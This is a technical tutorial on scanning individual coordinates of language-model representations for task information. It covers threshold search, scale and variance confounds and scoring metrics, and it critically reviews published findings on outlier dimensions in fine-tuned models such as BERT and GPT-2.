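# Scanning single coordinates of neural representations for task information: method, variance confounds and pitfalls

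## What a coordinate scan measures

A coordinate scan is a method for locating information inside a neural network. A language model represents a sentence as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the model BERT-base. To run a scan, a researcher collects sentences with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. For each position in the list, the researcher then trains a very simple classifier whose only input is the number in that position. The classifier's accuracy is that position's score.

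To say that the model stores sentiment at one position is to make several claims. If that position scores far above the rest, the score supports some of these claims much better than others.

### From a sentence to a vector

BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, with d the same for every token. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Inside a block, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal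 and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features once attention has mixed in "baseball" from earlier in the text. Each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream.

The model's final output has one vector per token, but a scan of sentences needs a single vector to represent each sentence. Some researchers average the token vectors. Others use the vector of one token, such as the marker that BERT's tokenizer puts at the start of every input.

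The numbers depend on the model's weights, which come from training, often in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing words (BERT) or the next token (GPT-2) in unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, usually with a small classifier, called the classification head, that takes the sentence's representation as input.

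### Coordinates, directions and lines

Suppose d is 3 and the representation of some sentence is x = (2, −1, 4). Each entry is a coordinate, so coordinate 1 is 2 and coordinate 2 is −1. Papers also call a coordinate a dimension or, loosely, a neuron.

A direction is a vector u of length one. Projecting x onto u gives the weighted sum u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃. For u = (1, 0, 0) this is 2, which is coordinate 1 of x. For u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, a blend of the first two coordinates. The line through the origin along u is a one-dimensional subspace. The vectors u and −u lie on the same line, and their projections differ only in sign. A classifier therefore performs equally well with either, as long as it can assign either class to either side of the cut-off.

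A coordinate scan is exhaustive only over single axes. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, ran a scan on eight language models and described it as testing every one-dimensional subspace, but they tested only the axes, 768 for most of their models. Even a three-dimensional space has infinitely many one-dimensional subspaces, which are the lines through the origin, and only three of them are axes. A researcher can test every coordinate individually, but searching combinations is harder. A vector of 768 coordinates already has 294,528 pairs, and finding the most informative subset of a given size is NP-hard, as *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out.

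### The question behind a scan

A probe is a classifier trained on the representations of a frozen model. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all d coordinates and picks the class based on whether the sum exceeds a cut-off. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B with some intermediate processing.

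A coordinate scan consists of d separate probes, each about as small as a probe can be. For coordinate i the threshold rule is

predict class 1 if xᵢ > t, otherwise class 0,

or the same rule with the classes swapped. The researcher chooses the cut-off t and the order of the classes on training sentences, then measures the accuracy sᵢ on other sentences. The output is the list s₁, …, s_d. Each entry answers one narrow question: how well does this one number predict the label?

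A coordinate's score depends on the sentences as well as on the model. If 70% of the reviews are positive, always predicting "positive" is right 70% of the time, so a coordinate that scores 72% is barely better. A coordinate with a low score may still be informative. If one class occupies the middle of the range and the other class occupies both ends, the coordinate's value is a good guide to the label, but a single cut-off will mostly miss the pattern.

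### Where the idea comes from

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that classify an object by a single attribute. His program, 1R, built a rule for each attribute on two thirds of a dataset, kept the rule with the fewest training errors, and scored it on the remaining third, averaging over 25 random splits. He compared 1R with C4, a program that learns decision trees and can combine attributes. Across 16 datasets, the single-attribute rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Two datasets accounted for much of that gap, which was 3.1 points on the other 14. One of the two was a set of chess endgames, where the best single-attribute rule was 67.6% accurate and C4 was 99.2% accurate.

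1R could split the range of a numerical attribute into several intervals, so it could separate a class in the middle of the range from one at both ends, which a single cut-off cannot do. But it shared a flaw that Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, observed in most practical learning algorithms: they dismiss an attribute as irrelevant when it is highly relevant in combination with others. The paper extended 1R to avoid this, but a plain coordinate scan has no such extension.

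Neuroscientists do something similar when they record from one cell and work out what its firing indicates about the stimulus. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) recounts the long debate over how much single cells can reveal. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to particular orientations, and some in the human medial temporal lobe fire for one particular person across different formats. But many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several task variables at once, which favours looking at the whole population. Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers, much like linear probes, on fMRI recordings, but each fMRI measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas every coordinate in a language model can be read exactly.

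*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) made single units interesting to people working on language models. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in sequence, only to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment, and a threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096. Work on individual neurons in transformers followed, much of it on grammatical properties such as number and tense. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) published one of the ranking methods that Antverg and Belinkov compare, which picks the most informative coordinates one by one. Its first step is a coordinate scan, since it tries every coordinate alone.

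### Are the axes special?

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) sets out a good argument that individual coordinates of the residual stream should not be special. Everything that reads from or writes to the stream does so through a matrix, so one could rotate the stream, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get a model that computes the same function with entirely different coordinates. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, a feature should spread over all of them, with roughly 1/√d of its magnitude in each. For d = 768 that is under 4%, and scanning the axes would be no better than scanning 768 random directions.

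The coordinate axes of real models are not arbitrary. In a 200-million-parameter transformer, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and should be about 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

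They mainly suspected Adam, the optimiser that most developers use to train transformers. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient (the slope of the training loss with respect to it), which makes the step depend on the choice of axes. For example, if the gradient for two weights is (5, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0), because the scaling removes the size and leaves the sign. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), whereas rotating the original step would give (0.6, 0.8). Plain gradient descent does not depend on the axes in this way. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, made copies of a transformer that computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent when trained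 with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention were 56% apart.

Singh's rotations act inside attention heads, so they leave the question open for the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. In a 12-million-parameter model, they found that the axes lost their special status when stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. The model is very small, but this is the experiment that Elhage and colleagues lacked. Adam also seems to work better with the standard axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), training got worse as the random rotations of the weights became broader in scope.

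The role of normalisation layers is less clear. These layers rescale each vector inside the model, and the usual version, LayerNorm, also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, so it is an obvious candidate for the cause of extreme coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme coordinates stayed. But *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that removing the standard normalisation layers, along with other changes to the block, reduced extreme coordinates, and that large per-coordinate learning rates, as used in Adam, were crucial for them to occur. Normalisation may help some values grow large while the optimiser causes that growth to occur along coordinate axes, which would fit both results, but neither experiment tests this directly.

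Whether a coordinate takes extreme values is a separate question from whether it carries meaningful content. De Varda and colleagues studied the second question in 12 language models. For each linguistic feature, they found the coordinate that correlated best with it on training data and measured the correlation on held-out data, which is a coordinate scan with correlation in place of accuracy. They then repeated the procedure on randomly rotated axes. The original axes did better on average for every type of feature, by 0.018 in correlation for syntax and up to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word relates to the senses. These margins are small but consistent, with the original axes ahead in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the feature. The best rotation they could find did much better than the original axes. The original axes' advantage over random rotations was close to zero before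 training and grew during it.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models of GPT-2 size and found that two models differing only in random seed represented concepts in frames about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. So if coordinate 217 predicts sentiment in one model, there is no reason to expect coordinate 217 to do the same in a model pretrained separately from scratch. This need not conflict with the previous result, since de Varda and colleagues let any coordinate of one model match any coordinate of another, and similar coordinates can recur across models at different indices.

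### Present, concentrated, used

Researchers use scans to support three claims. The first is that information about the label is *present* in the coordinate. A score well above the majority-class rate, on sentences not used to choose the coordinate or the cut-off, is direct evidence for this. It is the weakest of the three claims, because many coordinates can carry the same information.

The second is that the information is *concentrated* there. Testing this requires comparing the coordinate with a probe on the full vector, to see how much the coordinate leaves out, and with the other coordinates, to see whether it is unusual. One of Holte's datasets, where the task is to predict the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes, shows why the second comparison matters. 1R's rule, which used a single vote, was right 95.2% of the time, nearly as good as C4's 95.6%. When Holte deleted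 the best vote, a rule on one of the remaining votes still reached 86.8%, compared with 61.4% for always naming the larger party. Most of what the best vote revealed about party was therefore also available in the other votes, although the first comparison alone would have suggested concentration. Radford and colleagues inferred from their 0.58-point gap that almost all the sentiment information in their model was in one unit. The gap shows that the unit was nearly sufficient, but not that the other 4,095 units would have done badly without it.

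The third claim is that the model *uses* the coordinate, so that changing its value would change the output in the way the label suggests. Establishing this requires an intervention. A classifier's accuracy is not enough, because the researcher added the classifier and the model may compute its answer from something else. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at its positive or negative extreme during text generation, the model wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively. Antverg and Belinkov tested several rankings of coordinates in multilingual models and found that the coordinates that were best for a probe partly overlapped with those that most affected the model's predictions. Rudman and colleagues write that the value in a single coordinate "drives downstream model decisions", which is a claim about use, but their experiments measure how well a threshold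 on that coordinate predicts the label.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

The meaning of a high score also depends on which labels the model was given in training. Radford and colleagues' network had received no sentiment labels when they found the unit. The unit came to track sentiment because the network was trained to predict the next byte, though the text was product reviews, which contain a lot of opinion.

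Rudman and colleagues scanned models that they had first fine-tuned on the task, so the labels had already shaped the representations. In the simplest kind of classification head, each class has a weight vector, w₀ or w₁, and the model chooses class 1 when (w₁ − w₀) · x exceeds a fixed threshold, where x is the representation. Fine-tuning raises this quantity for sentences of class 1 and lowers it for sentences of class 0, which pushes the two groups apart along the direction w₁ − w₀. The groups then tend to differ on any coordinate where w₁ − w₀ has a large entry, so we should expect at least one coordinate of a well fine-tuned model to predict the label.

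Testing on held-out sentences guards against overfitting to the training sentences, but it does not remove this effect, because the separation that fine-tuning creates is real and extends to new sentences. To find out whether a coordinate carried the information before fine-tuning, a researcher has to run the same scan on the pretrained model, with the same sentences and labels, and compare the scores.

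## Running the scan step by step

Comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version is fair only if both scans follow the same procedure. The procedure leaves several choices open, and some of them change a coordinate's rank even when what the model represents stays the same.

### Choosing which numbers to read

The researcher first picks a layer. Rudman and colleagues used the last one, whose output goes to the classification head. A scan can also cover all layers at once. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) concatenated the vectors from all 12 layers of BERT-base into 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per text, then looked for the ones that help distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. With entries and coordinates counted from zero, entry i comes from layer ⌊i/768⌋ + 1, so entry 1,000 is coordinate 232 of layer 2. When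 more coordinates are scanned, more of them might score well by luck.

Blicharz and Grunwald call any such entry a neuron. Other researchers use the word only for the units inside the feed-forward step, and BERT-base has 3,072 of these per layer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied those units in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which ties the computation to the axes by design. In the residual stream, only side effects of training tie the computation to the axes. The scan is the same for both kinds of neuron.

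The next step is to choose which token to read. In a GPT-style model, each token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token has access to the whole text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, read the last token for this reason. The alternative is to take the mean or maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this blurs the result, because a neuron that responds to French nouns looks much like one that responds to French verbs when each is averaged over a French passage. An average can also vary with the length of the text.

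The sentences need as much thought as the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will also score well. If they are names of people who are not politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political will also score well.

The researcher then runs the model once on each of n sentences and stores the vectors as the rows of an n-by-d matrix X, with the labels in a separate list. Rudman and colleagues took their sentences from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. Hugging Face's *GLUE* page lists 67,349 training sentences for SST-2, the film-review task. With 768 coordinates per sentence, X holds about 52 million numbers, or roughly 200 megabytes. The remaining steps are arithmetic on the columns of X.

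The last preparation step is to split the rows into training and held-out sentences. An unbiased score for the winning coordinate requires a third set. GLUE comes already split. For example, MRPC, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, has 3,668 training pairs and 408 validation pairs. A fine-tuned model may separate the sentences it was fine-tuned on more cleanly than new ones, so a cut-off that works for the former may be slightly wrong for new sentences.

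### Fitting a cut-off to each coordinate

Column i of X holds one number per sentence. To find a cut-off for it, Rudman and colleagues computed the coordinate's mean μᵢ over a sample of 500 training sentences and tried 201 cut-offs around it:

predict class 1 if xᵢ > μᵢ + ε, otherwise class 0, for ε = −50, −49.5, …, 49.5, 50.

They reversed the inequality if the rule was right less than half the time, and kept the ε with the highest training accuracy.

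A scan has to allow both directions because the numbering of the classes is arbitrary. In GLUE, label 1 means "equivalent" in MRPC but "not entailment" in RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The scan should choose the direction on the training data. Choosing the better direction on the held-out sentences keeps every score at or above 50%, even for a useless coordinate.

The grid of ε values is unnecessary. Moving a cut-off around between two neighbouring data points changes no prediction, so n distinct values allow only n + 1 different splits, including the two that put every sentence in the same class. It is easy to test all of them:

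```
for each coordinate i:
    sort the n training sentences by x_i
    correct = number of sentences in class 1   # cut-off below every value
    best = max(correct, n - correct);  t = -infinity
    for k = 1 to n:                            # move the cut-off past sentence k
        if sentence k is in class 0: correct = correct + 1
        else:                        correct = correct - 1
        if k = n, or value k differs from value k+1:
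            score = max(correct, n - correct)  # second term: classes swapped
            if score > best:
                best = score
                t = midpoint of values k and k+1   (+infinity if k = n)
    store t and the direction that gave the best score
```

The running count makes the exact search fast, since each move of the cut-off changes the prediction for only one sentence. Sorting takes the most time, and the whole scan needs on the order of d·n·log n steps. For the 3,668 training pairs of MRPC and 768 coordinates, that is about 33 million elementary steps, so the exact search is faster than checking 201 cut-offs against every value, which takes 566 million.

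The scan keeps the best of many splits, so a coordinate with no information will still look slightly better than chance on the training sentences, but the held-out score corrects for this.

### Why the grid depends on scale

Multiplying a coordinate by ten can change the accuracy of the ε rule but not of exact search, which uses only the order of the values. Rudman and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and the argument here rests on arithmetic, not a published experiment.

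If eight sentences have the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 on a coordinate, and only the first is in class 0, any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.3 classifies all eight correctly. The mean is 0.95, so the grid's cut-offs near the data are −0.05, 0.45, 0.95, 1.45 and 1.95, and none falls in that gap. The grid therefore classifies at most 7 of 8 correctly, the same as always guessing class 1. Multiplying all the values by ten changes the mean to 9.5 and the gap to between 1 and 3, where the grid has cut-offs at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The grid then classifies all eight correctly, although the coordinate carries the same information as before.

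Coordinates with very large variance have the opposite problem. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the outlier dimension with the largest variance had an average variance of 3,511.82 (a standard deviation of about 59). The grid stops at 50, so it covers only 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the sentences lie beyond each end of the grid, and the rule cannot assign every sentence to the same class. On a task where 68% of the examples belong to one class, a useless coordinate of this size would score about 61%, compared with 68% for always guessing the larger class.

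Limiting the cut-offs to a grid does little harm when the two classes are equally common and similarly spread, because the best cut-off then lies close to the mean, which the grid always includes. It does more harm when one class is rarer or the distribution is skewed.

The grid step also matters when comparing pretrained and fine-tuned models. Rudman and colleagues report that the largest variance in BERT averaged 0.10 before fine-tuning and 4.87 after it. A grid step of 0.5 is therefore 1.6 standard deviations of that coordinate before fine-tuning and 0.23 after. In pretrained RoBERTa, where the largest variance is 0.02, one step is 3.5 standard deviations, so the mean is practically the only usable cut-off. This doesn't affect their own results, because they applied the rule only to fine-tuned models. But running the same code on both versions would show some improvement after fine-tuning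 just because the search had become finer.

Either exact search or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training sentences, with a correspondingly finer grid, removes the problem. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes a similar step that divides every neuron's value by ten times its standard deviation before fitting a classifier.

Other common scores have the same weakness. Kantamneni and colleagues select inputs by the absolute difference between the two class means, and Gurnee and colleagues use the same difference as a first filter. Multiplying a coordinate by ten multiplies that difference by ten, so coordinates with large values tend to score higher unless the researcher divides by the spread.

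### Choosing a score and a baseline

Plain accuracy can mislead, as results on MRPC show. Rudman and colleagues report that always predicting the majority class gives 68.38% accuracy, which corresponds to 279 of the 408 validation pairs. The best single coordinate in Pythia-70M, a small language model, had exactly the same accuracy.

Three alternatives to accuracy are common:

- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy within each class. A constant guess gets 100% of one class and 0% of the other, so it always scores 50%.
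- *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random example of class 1 has a higher value than a random example of class 0, with ties counting half. It needs no cut-off.
- *Log loss* applies to classifiers that output probabilities. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so lower is better and confident mistakes are expensive.

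To see how differently they behave, suppose that a coordinate follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, and that the class means lie half a standard deviation apart. That is a weak but real signal. With the class sizes of MRPC, the best possible values are these:

| Score | Constant guess | Weak coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 59.9% |
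| AUC | 0.5 | 0.638 |
| Log loss | 0.624 | 0.598 |

The most accurate cut-off for this coordinate puts nearly everything in the majority class. It improves accuracy by only two or three pairs out of 408, so a scan by accuracy would almost certainly miss the coordinate. Its balanced accuracy is also only 53%. A researcher who wants to report balanced accuracy should therefore choose the cut-off by balanced accuracy too, which in the search above means weighting each sentence by one over the size of its class.

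AUC is probably the best default for ranking coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on a threshold. This mattered in one set of tests, where they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, because a constant guess is 95% accurate at either end of that range. The only thing to fit for a single coordinate is its direction, since an AUC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7 with the classes swapped.

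However, a good AUC does not guarantee a good classifier. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) reports a classifier that used one neuron from an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) in Qwen3-8B. Its AUC was 0.665, but its accuracy at a fixed probability threshold of 0.5 was 53.9%. With classes of equal size and bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, an AUC of 0.665 would allow an accuracy of about 62%, so the choice of threshold may explain part of the gap. Reporting both AUC and accuracy makes such cases visible.

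Gurnee and colleagues used F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples the classifier finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 suited their tasks, where the positive class mattered more, but it suits MRPC badly because most of its pairs are positive. *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, a list of results from the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives 1,147 paraphrases among the 1,725 test pairs. Answering "paraphrase" every time therefore scores 66.5% accuracy and 79.9% F1. One published method on the list, which compares word vectors, does worse on both, with 65.4% and 75.3%.

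The other coordinates are a useful baseline, along with the constant guess. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares its chosen neuron with 20 random neurons from the same head and 20 from all the candidates, and in one of the models the chosen neuron did no better than a random one. A full scan already scores every coordinate, so this comparison requires no extra scoring.

But a coordinate can rank high even when its score is poor. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched the 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for ones that track medical diagnoses. Part of their measure depends only on how a neuron ranks among the others, so the top neuron for any diagnosis gets the maximum value on that part, however weak the association is. One of the neurons they selected had this maximum value but a p-value of 1.00 after correction for the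 number of neuron-diagnosis pairs tested.

### Logistic regression, and what a single cut-off misses

Many researchers fit a logistic regression to each coordinate instead of searching for a cut-off. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this for 61 binary tasks. They were mainly testing the latents of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of mostly zero numbers, but they ran the same test on the coordinates of the residual stream for comparison. The model is

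p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + b)),

where p is the probability of class 1, and the fit picks w and b to minimise log loss. They then recorded the lowest loss that any single input achieved.

Logistic regression on a single coordinate still classifies by a threshold. With w positive, p exceeds one half exactly when xᵢ > −b/w, and a negative w swaps the classes. Exact search picks the cut-off with the fewest errors, regardless of how far each misclassified value lies from it. Log loss also takes that distance into account, so a few extreme values can move the cut-off away from the one with the fewest errors. In return, the researcher gets probabilities and a score that changes smoothly, whereas accuracy jumps whenever a sentence's predicted class changes.

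Scale can matter here too. Some machine-learning software, including the Python library scikit-learn, adds a penalty on w² by default. If a coordinate's values are ten times larger, a w one tenth the size gives the same predictions at a hundredth of the penalty, which again gives large coordinates an advantage. The penalty can't always be dropped, because when a cut-off separates the classes perfectly, as in the example with eight sentences, the loss keeps falling as w grows and the fit never converges. A simple fix is to standardise the coordinates first. *SPARC* (2025), another study of sparse autoencoders, kept the default penalty but avoided the scale problem by converting each latent to a yes-or-no input for whether it was above zero.

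Logistic regression, like the threshold rule, does poorly when one class lies in the middle of the range. Suppose the four sentences of class 0 have the values −2, −1.8, 1.8 and 2, and the four of class 1 have −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The best single cut-off classifies 6 of 8 correctly. The AUC is exactly 0.5, and logistic regression sets w to zero because the two class means are equal, so the coordinate appears uninformative by both of these scores.

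A second scan on the distance from the mean, |xᵢ − μᵢ|, would detect this pattern but would double the number of candidates. Mutual information, which Knauer and Rodner used, measures how much knowing the value reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship. It is harder to estimate from few sentences, and it gives no rule for classifying a new sentence.

### More than two classes

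With K classes, the usual approach is to run K scans, each separating one class from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues turned their categorical features into more than 100 binary tasks this way. Each of these tasks is unbalanced. With ten equally common classes, for example, always answering "the rest" is 90% accurate, so balanced accuracy or AUC is a better metric than plain accuracy.

Every coordinate then has K scores, which the researcher has to merge. Taking the same number of coordinates from each class is a poor solution. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that an earlier ranking of neurons did this, and gave the example of one label with ten important neurons and another with two. The top ten would include five for each label, so three unimportant neurons would displace important ones. They instead averaged the absolute weights over all labels, which for a scan means averaging the K scores.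 Averaging favours coordinates that help a little with every class, so it makes sense to look at each coordinate's highest score as well.

The F-statistic from analysis of variance can also cover all the classes at once. It divides the variance between the class means by the variance within the classes, which makes it independent of scale. It only measures differences in means, so it also misses a class in the middle.

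### Plotting the result

The first plot shows each coordinate's held-out score against its index, with a horizontal line at the score of a constant guess. The index order is arbitrary, so neighbouring peaks are no more interesting than scattered ones. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest makes it easier to see whether one coordinate scores clearly above the rest or dozens score nearly as high.

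The second plot shows each coordinate's score against its variance. Rudman and colleagues drew it with a dashed line at five times the average variance, their threshold for an outlier dimension. For most models and tasks, they found that scores rose with variance. A logarithmic variance axis helps because variances can differ by factors of thousands. Some of an upward slope may come from the ε grid, which is coarser relative to the spread of low-variance coordinates. Repeating the scan on the same matrix with exact cut-offs would show how much.

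## What scans have found in language models

The plot of accuracy against variance comes from a study of outlier dimensions in language models by Rudman and colleagues. Researchers had found that deleting a few of these dimensions badly hurts a model's performance, but many still regarded them as a defect that distorts the representation. Rudman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuned models keep information about the task in these dimensions, which would explain the damage.

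### Eight models and five tasks

Four of the eight models (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) are encoders, in which each token's vector draws on the whole text. The other four (GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia) are decoders, in which each token's vector draws only on the text up to that token. The largest model has 410 million parameters, so all eight are tiny by current standards, and the results are best read as historical findings.

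Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five two-class GLUE tasks. Besides SST-2, MRPC and RTE, they used QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and QQP, in which it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They chose each model's training settings using QNLI and kept them for the other tasks. They used four random seeds per task, which gave 20 fine-tuned versions of each model.

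They then ran two experiments on the last layer. The first applied the threshold rule only to the coordinate with the highest variance, which they call the principal outlier dimension. The second applied the rule to every coordinate. This table gives accuracies averaged over the five tasks, with the loss relative to the full model in brackets:

| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best coordinate | Variance percentile of the best |
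|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90% | 79.66% (2.85%) | 79.91% (2.48%) | 99 |
| ALBERT | 85.38% | 80.13% (6.12%) | 83.67% (1.90%) | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06% | 74.71% (7.48%) | 76.24% (5.20%) | 76 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69% | 75.02% (11.44%) | 81.88% (3.9%) | 87 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23% | 65.84% (12.58%) | 67.60% (10.27%) | 58 |
| BERT | 83.58% | 69.43% (16.33%) | 82.21% (1.50%) | 97 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48% | 63.94% (19.12%) | 76.62% (4.44%) | 85 |
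| RoBERTa | 88.17% | 71.21% (19.23%) | 87.66% (0.43%) | 94 |

The losses are percentages of the full model's accuracy. For example, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 falls from 91.86% to 77.58%, which is a drop of 14.28 percentage points but counts as a loss of 15.54%.

### The highest-variance coordinate alone

The most striking result was in GPT-2, where a threshold on the highest-variance coordinate was 91.69% accurate on SST-2, compared with 91.77% for the full model. GPT-2's largest drop in accuracy was on MRPC, from 78.92% to 74.08%. The same experiment failed in DistilBERT, where accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.14% to 54.39%, only slightly above chance.

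The average for Pythia-410M combines very different results across tasks. On QNLI, the single coordinate matched the full model's accuracy of 91.41%. On RTE it fell to 47.66%, and on MRPC to 63.28%, which is worse than always guessing the majority class. Rudman and colleagues list Pythia-410M among the models whose outlier dimensions encode the task, but this is true for only three of the five tasks. Even those results may be unreliable, because all 15 accuracies they give for this model are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they tested it on very few examples.

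### Every coordinate

The full scan changes the picture for BERT and RoBERTa. On QNLI, BERT's largest outlier dimension lost about 22% of the full model's accuracy, but the fifth largest lost only 0.56%. RoBERTa's best coordinate on the same task lost 1.01%, compared with about 35% for its largest. These models did have a coordinate that nearly sufficed for the task, and the first experiment had simply tested the wrong one. (Choosing the best of several hundred scores also flatters the winner somewhat.)

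The best coordinate usually had high variance, though often not the highest. Its variance was at or above the 90th percentile in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task. If variance and accuracy were unrelated, we would expect about four at most. Rudman and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they support this with plots and percentiles and give no correlation coefficient.

Rudman and colleagues discuss two exceptions, RTE and MRPC. On RTE the correlation was mild in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and weaker in DistilBERT and the Pythias. The best coordinate was at the 31st percentile in DistilBERT and the 19th in Pythia-160M. Rudman and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the task is difficult. That seems right for DistilBERT, whose full model reached only 55.14%, so there was little information to locate. Similarly, on MRPC the full Pythia-70M reached 70.71%, barely above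 the 68.38% for a constant guess.

Pythia-70M learned the other tasks, QQP and SST-2, but its best single coordinates were much less accurate than the full model. On QQP, the full model was 86.88% accurate, while its best coordinate, at the 66th percentile for variance, was 70.54% accurate. On SST-2, the accuracies were 87.30% and 76.03%. Since the model had learned both tasks, their difficulty doesn't explain these results. The information was probably spread over many coordinates, or in a form that a single cut-off misses.

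The best coordinate also beat the full model in seven cases. Five were on RTE, where most of the models did badly, and the other two were in Pythia-410M, whose accuracies were suspiciously round. These cases are therefore weak evidence that discarding all but one coordinate helps.

### Outliers that persist through fine-tuning

Rudman and colleagues also counted how often each coordinate qualified as an outlier across the 20 fine-tuned versions of each model. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, some coordinates qualified in all 20. The three largest outliers of pretrained GPT-2 all remained outliers after fine-tuning. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no coordinate qualified in more than 70% of the versions. These results support the paper's general claim, that outliers from pretraining remain outliers regardless of task and seed, much better for GPT-2 and RoBERTa than for the two Pythia models.

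It is not very surprising that the outliers persist, because all 20 versions start from the same pretrained weights and the seeds affect only a few epochs of fine-tuning. The four most common outliers also had the same indices in BERT and DistilBERT, probably because DistilBERT's initial weights came from BERT's layers.

Fine-tuning also created new outliers. The number of outliers rose from 2 to 62 in BERT and from 4 to 64 in RoBERTa, although the figures after fine-tuning count every coordinate that qualified in any of the 20 versions, so a single version may have had far fewer. In Pythia-160M, the number fell from 35 to 27, and the average variance of the largest outlier fell from 32.71 to 9.85.

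Rudman and colleagues conclude from the persistence of the outliers that fine-tuning adapts the same few coordinates to store information about different tasks. This is plausible for GPT-2, whose highest-variance coordinate did fairly well on every task. It is less plausible for BERT, whose highest-variance coordinate did badly while a different one did well. The paper gives the variance percentile of each best-performing coordinate but not its index, so readers can't tell whether the same coordinate did best across tasks and seeds. It also doesn't establish whether any of these coordinates predicted the labels before fine-tuning.

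Much of what a scan finds in a fine-tuned BERT is probably a product of the fine-tuning. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (Fukuhata and Kano, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for this. With BERT's pretrained layers frozen and two new layers trained on top, accuracy was 78.4% on SST-2 and 69.1% on QNLI. With the whole model fine-tuned, it was 94.8% and 88.7%.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, kept only two or three coordinates of its final sentence vector, and passed those to the model's own classification head. They picked the best sets on validation data and scored them on separate test data, so that the selection would not inflate the scores. The best pair reached 94.2% on SST-2 and 87.9% on QNLI, both less than a percentage point below the full vector. The clearest failure was on MNLI, an entailment task with three classes, where the best pair reached 75.1% and the full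 vector 83.2%.

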